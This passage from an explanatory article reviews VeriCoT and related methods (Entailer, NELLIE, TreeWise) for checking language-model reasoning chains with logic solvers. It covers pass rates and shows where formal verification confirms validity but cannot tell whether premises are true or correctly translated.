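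| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing was a strong sign of a correct answer on the logic puzzles, but on the biomedical questions a passing chain was only about four percentage points more likely than a failing one to have a correct answer. Most chains failed in each of the three tests, and most failing chains still had correct answers. Outside logic puzzles, we shouldn't treat a failure as strong evidence that an answer is wrong.

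When the researchers switched off premise generation, the share of chains that passed fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Nearly every verified chain therefore seems to depend on premises that a language model supplied during the check.

VeriCoT's feedback can also improve a model's reasoning. When the researchers told the model which steps had failed and let it try again, the pass rate rose by a relative 46% on average, so a rate of 20% would become about 29%. Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on verified chains raised its pass rate by a relative 18%.

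### What a logic solver can and cannot settle

A solver can determine whether one formula follows from others, regardless of whether the conclusion is true. The earlier example argued that armor conducts electricity because it is made of metal and metal conducts heat. Entailer's check might accept this argument because all the statements are true, but the solver Z3 would reject it because nothing in the formulas connects heat with electricity.

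VeriCoT would then look for a premise to connect them, and the model might write that anything that conducts heat well also conducts electricity. This premise makes the argument valid, but it is false, since diamond conducts heat very well and is an electrical insulator. The formal check makes the mistake easier to see by turning a hidden gap in the reasoning into an explicit premise, but someone still has to notice that the premise is false.

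VeriCoT can also use a language model to judge whether each premise from a document is supported by that document, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. The model approved 87% to 96% of the premises from documents or questions and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. Because these judgments come from a model, they have the same basic weakness as Entailer's self-check.

The translation can also be wrong. Suppose the benefits document also required the child to be in school, and the model left this out of its formula. Z3 would correctly find that Charlie's eligibility follows from the formula, although it doesn't follow from the document.

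An example from Feng and colleagues shows how easily a formula can differ from what people take it to mean. Their premise about ages sets only an upper limit of 18, so it is consistent with the claim that Charlie is at most 15. They write that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction if the chain had included that claim, but Z3 would find only that the claim doesn't follow from the premise. VeriCoT would then look for another premise to support the false claim.

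General statements with exceptions are particularly hard to translate. If "Birds can fly" becomes "All birds can fly", the premise is false, and it follows that penguins can fly. "Most birds can fly" is true, but nothing follows from it about penguins. Entailer's checks never required a choice between these meanings, but a formal system does, and the solver can't determine which one the writer intended.

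A method from December 2025 reasons backward from a hypothesis and translates only part of the text into symbols. Sentences that are awkward to express in logic can stay in English, but a language model then has to judge them. PROOF-R1, from September 2026, trains models on formally verified steps. This should make their arguments valid more often, but verification alone doesn't train them to use true premises.

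### Entailer's method with a newer model

It is hard to find a system from 2025 or 2026 that keeps Entailer's whole method and replaces T5 with a prompted general-purpose model. Each of the systems above changes at least one important part:

| System | Writes premises for every answer option | How it judges the truth of premises | What can end a branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer | Yes | The same model scores them | The model's own belief |
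| NELLIE | Yes | The same model can reject them | A stored fact |
| TreeWise | Yes | No separate check | A passage or stored fact |
| TreeWise with microtheories | Yes | No separate check | A passage or a statement by GPT-4 |
| VeriCoT | No, it checks one existing chain | A language model can judge them | Not applicable |

Maieutic prompting, an earlier related method from 2022, also builds explanations recursively from a model's own statements. Weir and colleagues point out in the NELLIE paper that maieutic prompting connects statements by whether they count for or against one another, and doesn't require premises to entail a conclusion.

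The missing system should not be difficult to build. TreeWise already prompts a chat model to write premises for each hypothesis, and BaRDa provides separate prompts for judging truth and entailment. Researchers could combine these prompts, let branches end in statements the model affirms, and compare the results with the same model's direct answers.
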